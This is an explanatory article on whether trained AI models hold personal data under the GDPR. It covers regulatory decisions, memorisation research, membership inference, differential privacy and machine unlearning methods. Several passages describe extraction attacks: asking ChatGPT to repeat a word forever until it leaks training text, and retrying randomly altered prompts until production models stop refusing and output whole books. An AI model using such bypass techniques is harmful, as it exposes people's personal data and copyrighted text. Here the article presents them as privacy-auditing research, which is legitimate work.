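A company that trained a model on text from the open web usually cannot list the people whose details were in that text, but European privacy law may still require it to show that none of those details remain in the weights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If a model's weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply when the company sells or publishes them. Otherwise, the company needs a legal basis for using them and has to answer requests from the people concerned.

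### The European test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a test for models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Some models fail at once because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data, such as a model fine-tuned to copy one person's voice. For the rest, the EDPB starts from the view that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody intended it. Such a model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

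- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident

The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data, though it need not be zero. A regulator has to consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and other information that could help to identify someone. A model anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one only a company's employees can use. GPT-2, which output one person's contact details, would probably fail, even if everyone else's data were well protected.

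The EDPB lists evidence that a developer can offer, including which sources the developer left out, how it filtered the data, and whether it used a training method that limits what the model retains. Code reviews and audits can show that the developer took these steps. The developer can also report test attacks on the finished model, including attempts to make it repeat training text, reconstruct records, or infer who was in the data. Regulators may ask who ran these tests and how, and how the amount of training data compares with the number of weights.

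No item on the list proves that a model holds no personal data. The ratio of data to weights, for example, shows only that a model cannot have kept everything. By the estimate of Morris and colleagues, a model with a billion weights still has room for about 4.5 million records of 100 bytes, roughly the size of a name, address and phone number. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Failing to find personal data therefore does not prove that there is none, much as a clean backdoor scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

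Given this uncertainty, the law puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

In the EDPB's view, the GDPR would not apply to the operation of a model that was trained unlawfully on personal data but made anonymous before anyone used it. The earlier breach should therefore not make the model's later use unlawful, although regulators can still penalise the training. The developer has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, not just assert it. If personal data remain, regulators decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects later use, and another company that deploys the model should have checked where the data came from.

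### Comparing the model with and without a person

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026, replace the 2014 criteria on which the Opinion relied. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October. The draft covers data of every kind and sets three criteria: no record is unique to one person, nobody can link the data to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

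The third criterion matters most for a trained model, which does not usually contain separate records. The EDPB notes that someone can prompt a model with what they already know about a person to infer something new. The inference is specific if it concerns a single identified person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests and rely on the data under test rather than general knowledge.

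The EDPB suggests tracing how an inference arises to find out whether it relies on a person's data. If that is impossible, an assessor can remove the person's records from the original and produce a second version of the data from what remains. The inference depends on that person's data if it works only from the first version, and comes from the population at large if it works equally well from both.

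For a neural network, the second version is a model retrained without the person, which is also the standard researchers use to judge unlearning. Retraining a large language model for each person would be far too expensive. Where neither method is possible, the assessor can instead show, under the draft, that the inference could have come from general knowledge. This creates a presumption that others may rebut.

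Take a model that gives three pieces of information about three people. The examples are invented.

| Output | Where it comes from | After retraining without that person's records |
|---|---|---|
| A private person's phone number | One web page | The model no longer gives the number |
| A minister's birthplace | Thousands of pages | The model no longer gives it reliably |
| That a man from Helsinki speaks Finnish | Pages about other people | The model still says so |

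The phone number is correct, which is strong evidence that the model memorised it. Even if someone supplies the name and area code, a blind guess at the remaining seven digits succeeds once in ten million tries. The third output is a plausible guess. It is personal data once the model has produced it, and it may harm the man if it is wrong, but the weights need not hold anything about him, so deleting his data would not stop the model from producing it.

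The minister's birthplace shows why the definition of a record matters. Machine learning researchers usually define a record as one training example, such as a single page. Removing one page out of thousands would change nothing, so by that definition the model depends on no record. The EDPB defines a record as all the values in the data that are known to relate to the same individual. Removing everything about the minister would remove the fact, so by the board's comparison the model relies on her data.

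A correct output may also fall outside the third criterion if nobody can recognise it as correct. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers salaries from a dataset on a large organisation's staff, but the method can be relied on to be right for only one employee, and there is no way to tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as a violation. The same reasoning might apply to a model that outputs 999 made-up phone numbers for every real one, unless a user can check the numbers by ringing them.

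Anonymous data can also become identifiable later. The EDPB expects re-identification to become easier with time, and notes that AI agents will probably reduce the effort needed to find additional information and run the attacks. If the likelihood of identifying someone is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again and whoever processes them is accountable. A model that passes a test one year may therefore fail it the next, and a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

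### Orders to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, including unlawful processing. Exceptions cover areas such as freedom of expression, legal obligations and research. Regulators can also order erasure without a request. According to the EDPB's 2024 Opinion, they may require a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may consider whether the developer could retrain. The Opinion mentions unlearning only as a possible safeguard and does not specify what result would count as erasure from the weights.

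The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has avoided that question by ordering companies to destroy entire models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 it made a similar demand of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' consent. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photos from its face-recognition system and the algorithms developed from them. Once a model is destroyed, the only thing left to verify is that no copies remain. But these were specialised systems, and the orders did not establish what a company should do when a few people's data went into a general language model that was very expensive to train.

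Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated ChatGPT, focusing on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems, so they relied mainly on its written submissions, interviews with its staff, and their own tests of ChatGPT as users.

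OpenAI said that it could not remove a person's data from a trained model. Each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of any one example spreads through the weights, and OpenAI keeps no index of which examples changed which weights. Instead, it puts the person's name or other verified details on a blocklist, stops ChatGPT from responding to prompts or producing outputs that contain them, and filters them out of later training. It does this only when it can confirm that the information belongs uniquely to the person asking, which is often impossible, and it may refuse requests from public figures.

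The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners concluded that OpenAI had not given people a way to withdraw consent and have their data deleted from the two models. They recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models on personal information it had collected in Canada without consent, or demonstrate why it could not. By the time of the final report, OpenAI had retired both models and introduced a tool that masks personal information in training data, but it maintained that removing all of it was neither feasible nor desirable.

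The federal office's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* reports that the four regulators then reached different results. The federal office accepted the masking, the blocklist and OpenAI's other measures as adequate for handling deletion requests, and declared the complaint conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta left the complaint unresolved because OpenAI's models still depend on scraped data for which it does not have, and cannot get, the consent their laws require. Quebec also found the consent issue unresolved. None of them determined what any model's weights held. The federal decision in practice allows a company to keep the information in a model if it reliably keeps that information out of the answers.

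In *Laksh Vir Singh Yadav v Union of India*, the Delhi High Court enforced a right to be forgotten without requiring changes to a model's weights. The court's *Supplementary Pronouncement of Judgement* (2026) lists the case before Justice Sachin Datta on 29 May. Many of the petitioners had been acquitted, but searches for their names still brought up the old charges. Supreme Court Observer's *When a name becomes a sentence* explains that the court directed search engines and legal databases to remove such names from their search results while leaving the court record intact. The court also provided for masking names in the public online copies of judgments. Relief is not ordinarily available for offences against women or children, or for breaches of public trust.

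The ruling does not address language models that have already trained on those judgments, according to *From Acquittal to Anonymity* (2026), an analysis by the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body. DSCI adds that no reliable standard exists for verifying that a model has unlearned something, and that it is unclear whether the duty would fall on the developer, the distributor or the company deploying the model. The lawyers Mishra (2026) interviewed for *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* disagreed on what to ask for. Nikhil Narendran thought that models cannot currently forget specific data and that the law should stop them from disclosing it. Kamesh Shekar of The Dialogue, a policy group, saw the problem as being that deleting the source data does not remove what a model has learned from it. Anshul Verma wanted output filters and auditable records, with unlearning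 where feasible.

### How much a model can be made to repeat

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its models do not contain or store copies of the information they learned from. This is true in the sense that the weights hold no text files. But researchers have recovered long passages word for word from language models, and anyone who has the weights can measure how easily a passage can be recovered.

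The usual test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a text, gives the model the first 50, and examines how it would continue. With the weights, an auditor can multiply the probabilities the model gives to each of the next 50 tokens to get the chance that it reproduces the passage exactly. For that chance to exceed 50%, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6%. A model does not reach that average on a long passage of original prose just by being good at predicting English.

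In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied this test to whole books. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages more than half the time. An earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised about 4% of it. Most of the books tested were barely memorised by any model, so one book's result is weak evidence about another's, and an average over many books would have hidden the worst case.

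The calculation also finds passages that a few queries would miss. If the chance of an exact continuation is 0.1%, an auditor who tries the prompt once will almost certainly miss the passage, but someone who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting it. The EDPB's test depends on what an outsider is reasonably likely to do, and 3,000 short queries cost very little.

Companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights can add refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, and if it complied, kept asking for more. When a model refused, they tried many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They then measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly exact blocks. For the first Harry Potter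 novel the results were:

| Model | Did it need altered requests? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, many more | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, which does not show whether the rest of the book was in its weights.

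Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated often, such as quotations from a famous novel, than a private person's address, which may appear on a single page. But Eichin and colleagues found that a few occurrences can be enough. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2023 to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes began writing out text from its training data. With about $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and about 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information.

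ChatGPT rarely repeated training text in ordinary conversation, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have thought it much safer than it was. The same objection applies to accepting output filters as a form of deletion, because a filter for someone's name works against the prompts its designers foresaw but does nothing if the weights leak. The EDPB therefore treats extraction from the model separately from disclosure through queries, and notes that output measures may reduce only the second risk.

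### Inferring who was in the data

Membership inference requires less than extraction because it only has to establish that a record was in the corpus. That alone can be harmful. Learning that someone's record helped train a model for patients with a particular disease reveals their diagnosis. The EDPB gives a milder example, in which someone can infer from the data that a person belongs to a rowing club.

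A simple test would call a record a member if the model's loss on it is low, but a model also predicts easy text well without having seen it. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrects for this by working out what the loss on that particular record should be. In its full form it has four steps:

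1. Train many reference models on random halves of a similar dataset, so that about half of them have seen the record and half have not.
2. Measure each reference model's confidence p in the correct answer for the record, and convert it to a score, log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the results roughly bell-shaped.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models that saw the record and another to the scores of those that did not.
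4. Compute the same score for the model under test, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

Suppose the scores average 4 for models that saw the record and 2 for those that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the model under test scores 4.5, that score is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data, which is a ratio of 20. If the averages were 2.1 and 2, the same score would give a ratio of only about 1.3.

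On classifiers of small images, the attack identified 8.4% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. The researchers argue that a test should be judged by how many members it finds at a very low false-alarm rate, because an attacker who is certain about a few people does more harm than one who guesses slightly better than chance about everyone. This standard fits the EDPB's requirement that the risk be insignificant for each person.

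Training the reference models takes most of the attack's compute. Carlini and colleagues trained up to 256 of them, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for the largest language models. Researchers had therefore tried tests on language models that needed less compute. These mostly did little better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the tests were too weak or the models leaked too little.

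In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained the reference models needed to run the full attack on language models of 10 million to 1 billion weights. They used more than 20 billion tokens to train the reference models. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5) under realistic training conditions. Many verdicts on individual records were no more stable than a coin toss, since retraining with different random numbers could reverse them. Success at membership inference also had no simple relation to other measures of leakage, such as extraction.

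These results offer developers some reassurance, since even a well-funded attacker can rarely tell whether a typical page was in the corpus. But they describe typical records in models of up to a billion weights, and a model can repeat a few records in full even when the attack's average success is close to chance. A failed membership test is therefore weak evidence that a particular person's data are absent or have been erased.

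Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) describe a different problem with positive results in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To prove that a model trained on a record, an accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag the record if the model had not trained on it. This requires knowing how the test behaves under the null hypothesis, meaning on models trained in the same way without the record. Nobody outside the company can produce such models, and for the largest ones the company would not produce them either.

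Accusers often measure the test's false-alarm rate on substitute text that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles mention different events and people, so a program could tell them from older articles by date without consulting the model. The false-alarm rate on the newer articles therefore does not show what the rate would be for the disputed record.

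Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of proof that a model trained on particular data. One is verbatim extraction of a passage so long and distinctive that the model could not have produced it by chance. For the other, a person picks a number at random from a million possibilities and puts it on her web page before anyone collects the data. Later she has the model score all million. Her random choice supplies the missing null hypothesis. If the model had never trained on her page, her number would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would land in the top 1,000 only once in a thousand times. Neither method can prove that a model did not train on something. A company that holds the corpus can search it for a person directly.

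### Limiting what training can retain

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end, by restricting how much any one record can affect the model in the first place. The definition compares two corpora, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M, which uses random numbers, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every such pair and every set S of possible models

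P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small, training with the record and training without it produce nearly the same distribution of models. The term δ allows for rare failures and should be far smaller than one over the number of records.

This gives a limit on every membership test. Take S to be the set of models on which a given test would answer "member". The probability of S is the test's detection rate if the record was in the corpus and its false-alarm rate if it was not, so

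detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With differential privacy at ε = 1 and negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 5% of non-members can detect at most 2.718 × 5%, or about 14%, of members. Flagging 5% of people at random would detect 5% of members. The limit holds even if an attacker has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other record in the corpus, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. An anonymity claim based on this limit stays valid as attacks improve, unlike one based on passed tests. Differential privacy also bounds the difference in the EDPB's comparison of a model with and without a person's data, and the board names it among the training methods regulators should look for. The board has not said how small ε must be for the risk to count as insignificant.

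The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is to calculate separately how each example would move the weights at each training step, shrink any movement above a fixed length, add the movements together and then add random noise. No example can move the weights by more than the fixed length in a step, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The noise also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn, so training needs much larger batches and more computing power, and the model still ends up weaker.

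Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a language model with 1 billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10. By the same formula, a test with 5% false alarms could detect at most 37% of members. Google found no detectable memorisation when it gave the model 50-token openings from its training data and checked the 50 tokens that followed. But VaultGemma scored lower than Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, with about 26% against 38% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and about 11% against 40% on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Google said its overall usefulness was comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

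The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a person may appear in several. For two sequences, ε doubles to 4 and the limit on the same test rises to about 98%. A real attack might do far worse, but the proof no longer rules out a result that high. Google acknowledges that VaultGemma can provide a fact that many sequences contain. In the invented examples above, it would be very unlikely to repeat the phone number from a single page, but it could still give the minister's birthplace, which relies on her data by the EDPB's definition. To protect a person's record as the draft guidelines define it, a developer would have to find and group everything in the corpus that relates to her before training.

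## What counts as erasing data, and when can it be guaranteed?

A developer who trained a model without differential privacy has no proven limit on how much the model retains from any one record. If a person asks the developer to erase their data, deleting it from the corpus does not change the weights. The developer also has to change the model, and needs a criterion for when the change is sufficient.

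The standard for comparison is again a model retrained without the data to be erased. Those data are called the forget set, and the rest of the corpus is the retain set. Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one weight by weight doesn't work, because even two training runs on the same corpus end with different weights. Each run usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order.

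In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) compare two distributions of models: those a developer could get by training with a record and then unlearning it, and those the developer could get by training without it. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. By this definition, erasure is a property of a procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a single set of weights. The evidence that a record is gone is that the developer followed a suitable procedure correctly, and Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the developer is honest.

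### Arranging training so that deletion is cheap

Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), their method computes the model from a small number of sums over the training data, so deleting a record means updating those sums. For example, a spam filter might store only how many spam and ordinary messages contain each word. Subtracting a deleted message from those counts gives exactly the filter that retraining without that message would give.

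Cao and Yang's method works if the learning algorithm decides which sums it needs before it starts. Each training step of a neural network depends on the earlier ones, and Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the method does not scale to these networks.

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) limits how far a record's influence can spread. The developer divides the corpus into shards, with each record in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training and answer queries by voting. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The other models were never trained on the record, so the unlearning is exact.

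With 20 shards, one deletion takes about 5% of the computation of a full retraining. If 20 requests for random records arrive together, each shard has a (19/20)^20, or 36%, chance of containing none of those records, so the developer would retrain about 64% of the shards on average. With 60 requests the figure is 95%, and SISA saves almost nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that requests are rare, citing a rate of about one per million records. But at that rate a corpus of a billion records would receive 1,000 requests, and handling them together would mean retraining all 20 shards.

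Deleting the data of one person who appears on 20 pages in randomly chosen shards would also force the developer to retrain about 64% of the shards, unless the developer had put all her pages in one shard beforehand.

SISA also reduces retraining within a shard. The developer adds the shard's data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice. Retraining can restart from the weights saved just before the slice containing the deleted record. For a single deletion, this cuts the shard's retraining by up to a third on average, so with 20 shards of 50 slices each, one deletion takes about 3.4% of the computation of a full retraining.

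SISA reduces accuracy because each model sees only a small part of the data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, it handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photos 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19.45 points.

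The loss was much smaller when each model started from a network already trained on public data. With 10 shards, these models lost about 4 points on a 100-class task. However, the shards then cover only the later training, so erasing a record from the public data would mean retraining from the start.

### Confining data to a removable part

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement for a large language model. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, called experts. The developer first trains a model on public text. Each owner of a private dataset then freezes a copy of that model and trains one new expert on the private data, along with a row of numbers that determines when the router uses it. The experts can be combined without further training. Deleting an expert and its row removes every part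 of the model that the owner's data influenced.

The researchers tested this with seven datasets standing in for private ones, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The largest model had 37 billion weights, used 20 billion at a time, and did 41% better on average than the public model across 31 tasks. An optional last step tunes the whole router on public text that resembles the private data. A developer who used this step would have to repeat it after removing an expert to make the removal exact.

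FlexOlmo removes a whole dataset at once. If one person in a dataset asks for deletion, the dataset's owner has to retrain the expert trained on it. Removing anything from the public model also requires retraining that model.

Sometimes a developer wants to remove a subject that is scattered through the corpus, such as the biology needed to make a weapon. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes using masks during training to control which data update which part of a network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

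- Text labelled as being on the subject updates only the reserved part.
- For some of the text labelled as being on other subjects, they switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- All other text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They tried this on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained without the biology articles, probably because biology also appears in articles with other labels. The method used the equivalent of 5% to 6% more computation. When they retrained the model on biology, it took 350 steps to regain its lost knowledge, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, a method applied after training.

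The method also tolerates missing labels. In a smaller test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates that part too.

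Shilov and colleagues do not prove a bound on what remains. Unlabelled text trains all the weights together, so the reserved weights can affect how the others develop. The models were small, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text on the subject rather than whether they could do anything dangerous. The developer must choose the subject before training, so the method cannot help a person who asks for deletion afterwards.

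### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning relaxes the exact definition. The unlearned model's distribution may differ from the retrained model's, but only by a proved amount. Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained one. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

P[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[R ∈ S] + δ

P[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[U ∈ S] + δ

These inequalities have the same form as differential privacy and similarly limit how well any test can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one, but they concern only the data that someone asked to delete. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. At ε = 10, the certificate guarantees very little, because e^ε is about 22,000 and a test could flag every unlearned model but only one in 22,000 retrained models.

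Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, explain why unlearned weights that are close to the retrained ones can still reveal deleted data. Suppose a linear model has one weight for each feature, and only one person in the data has a certain feature. A model trained without her would give that feature a weight of exactly zero. If unlearning leaves a weight of 0.001, anyone who reads the weights can tell that she was in the data.

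Their method works for linear models with a convex loss, which means that a graph of the loss against the weights is shaped like a bowl. They also add a penalty on large weights, which ensures that the bowl has exactly one lowest point, and training finds it. Deleting a record changes the bowl slightly and moves the lowest point. The slope and curvature of the new bowl at the old weights show roughly where the new lowest point is, and the method moves the weights there in one calculation, called a Newton step:

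new weights = old weights − slope / curvature

With many weights the curvature is a matrix, and the method multiplies the slope by its inverse.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts the same number, w, for everyone, and its loss is the sum of squared errors with no penalty. If the records are 2, 4 and 9, training gives their average, 5. To delete the 9, we take the loss on the other two, (w − 2)² + (w − 4)². At w = 5 its slope is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8, and its curvature is 4. The Newton step gives 5 − 8/4 = 3, the average of 2 and 4, which is exactly what retraining would give.

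The step is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, the curvature varies, so the step lands close to the lowest point but not on it. The direction of the small remaining slope can reveal something about the deleted record.

To hide this, Guo and colleagues add a random tilt to the bowl during the original training. The leftover slope is then hard to distinguish from a slightly different random tilt. The certificate holds as long as the leftover slopes from all deletions add up to no more than

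σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the tilt. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this limit is about σ/4.4. The program calculates an upper bound on the slope each deletion leaves, keeps a running total, and retrains the model from scratch when the total would pass the limit. A larger tilt allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. Unusual records use up more of the limit than typical ones because they have more influence on the weights.

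In a test on a million photographs of places, the method could handle more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 before the model needed retraining, but supporting that many reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. The certificate covered only a linear model that used the output of a large network. Other researchers had trained that network on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate did not cover the people whose pictures were in that training set.

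*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when a model has many weights relative to the amount of data, removing even one record while keeping the model accurate takes at least two Newton steps under the paper's form of certificate.

Guo and colleagues could not extend the method to neural networks, whose loss is not convex and has many minima. Retraining may reach a different minimum from the original training, so the Newton step has no single target. The curvature can also be zero or negative in some directions, which may make the step very large or cause it to increase the loss.

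### Certificates for neural networks

Methods for neural networks use random noise to make the unlearned and retrained models hard to tell apart. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise at every step of the original training and keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero. If training runs long enough, the distribution of the final weights depends only on the data, not on the starting weights. To delete records, the developer continues the noisy training without them, which moves the distribution towards the one that retraining would give.

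Chien and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of steps for smooth losses, even non-convex ones. But the proved rate can be extremely slow, because it depends on a constant that grows exponentially with the square of the distance allowed. They considered the bound too loose to use on neural networks and tested only logistic regression. At ε = 1, with 100 records deleted, accuracy was about 90% for telling handwritten 3s from 8s and 98% for CIFAR-10, where a network trained on public data had already processed the images.

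*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) describes a method that adds noise only after training ends. The developer saves a copy of the weights partway through the original training. To delete records, the developer returns to that copy, trains on the remaining data for as many steps as the original training had left, and adds noise to the result. The noise required is proportional to the share of the data deleted and falls as the developer rewinds further; rewinding to the start is the same as retraining from scratch.

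The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that no record can produce an update above a fixed size. It also assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, which takes too much computation in practice, so Mu and Klabjan used large batches and estimated the constants from samples. They also had to replace a standard component of their networks with a smooth one.

Their largest network had 11.2 million weights and classified photos of 100 celebrities as male or female. They deleted all photos of about 2% of the celebrities. Rewinding 44% of the training took 2.06 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original training. The AUC on new photos was 0.962, compared with 0.984 for a model retrained without noise.

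However, these results used a small, fixed amount of noise. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that every certified method they tested, including their own, gave useful accuracy only at very high values of ε. They say such values are useful for comparing settings but have no specific theoretical meaning.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, make no assumptions about the loss or about how the developer trained the original model. Their main method has three steps:

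1. Treat all the weights as one long list of numbers and, if the list's overall length exceeds a fixed limit, scale it down to that limit. The starting point is then at most twice the limit away from any retrained model treated the same way.
2. Continue training on the retain set, capping the size of each update and adding random noise to every weight, until the noise is enough for the chosen ε and δ.
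3. Train on the retain set in the ordinary way to restore accuracy. This step never uses the forget set, so it cannot weaken the certificate.

The certificate compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same steps.

The researchers deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 weights, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. They counted how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy, where guessing gives 10%:

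| Accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

A further test used a larger network trained on public images, with training and unlearning applied only to three new layers at the end. Unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy on a 100-class task, and retraining took 34.

The noise causes more trouble as networks grow. In one run on the 20,000-weight network, the norm of the weight vector was capped at 20, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight. The noise added in a single step therefore had a norm of about 0.25 × √20,000, or 35, which exceeds the cap. With a billion weights and the same noise per weight, it would be about 7,900.

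In the same run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass of ordinary training. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information survived the noise. But by the settings they report, each noisy step also halved the existing weights, so after 30 steps the original weights' contribution had shrunk to about a billionth of its initial size. The advantage over retraining may therefore have had little to do with the original model.

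*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) also adds noise while training on the retain set and aims for guarantees specific to the record to be deleted. The paper notes that such methods are useful only if they take far fewer steps than retraining.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers a limited number of deletions. In Guo and colleagues' method, that number depends on the size of the random tilt, which the developer must choose before training. In Mu and Klabjan's method, the guarantee weakens as deletions add up if the noise and the number of steps stay the same. The noise in Koloskova and colleagues' method does not depend on the size of the forget set, because the limit in the first step holds however much the deleted data influenced the model.

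A model trained with differential privacy is already certified for small deletions, so the developer does not need to change it. Google's VaultGemma, for example, is certified for the deletion of any one training sequence, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful for many sequences at once.

Chien and colleagues prove their result for deletion requests that do not depend on the models already released, although they say it could be extended to requests that do. A person who asks for deletion because a chatbot has just given out her phone number is making such a model-dependent request.

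Even a perfect certificate guarantees only that the model is like one trained without certain records. If other records contain the same fact, a retrained model learns it too, as with the minister's birthplace in the earlier example. A model can also make correct predictions about people whose records were deleted, using what it learned from other people's records. Mu and Klabjan trained a small network to predict from intensive-care records whether a patient would stay in hospital longer than a week. They then removed about 1% of the records by deleting patients at random, and retrained from scratch. The AUC on the removed records was 0.745 before and after retraining.

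Koloskova and colleagues aim to remove particular data points, and they offer no guarantee for removing a concept, such as Harry Potter, from a language model. A person who wants her phone number erased wants the model to lose a fact, so the developer has to put every record containing the number in the forget set. If the developer deletes one web page with the number but misses a copy on another, the certificate can be valid and the model may still repeat the number.

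## How close do fast unlearning methods come to retraining?

Exact unlearning takes little compute only if the developer planned for it before training, and the noise that certified methods add does more harm to larger networks. Developers therefore mostly remove things from a finished language model by approximate unlearning, in which they fine-tune the model briefly so that it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Nobody has proved a limit on how much such a model can differ from a retrained one, so researchers have to test both and compare them.

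### Three ways to make a language model forget

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. It lowers the probability that the model gives to the forget set by minimising

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of the answer y after the prompt x.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In a simple classifier, each example pushes on the score of its correct answer with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This push fades in ordinary training as p rises towards 1, but in gradient ascent p falls towards 0 and the push grows to full strength, so examples the model has already forgotten keep moving the weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model briefly gets closer to the retrained one, then moves away from it, losing all general usefulness and writing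 gibberish.

Most developers add a term that protects the model's other knowledge:

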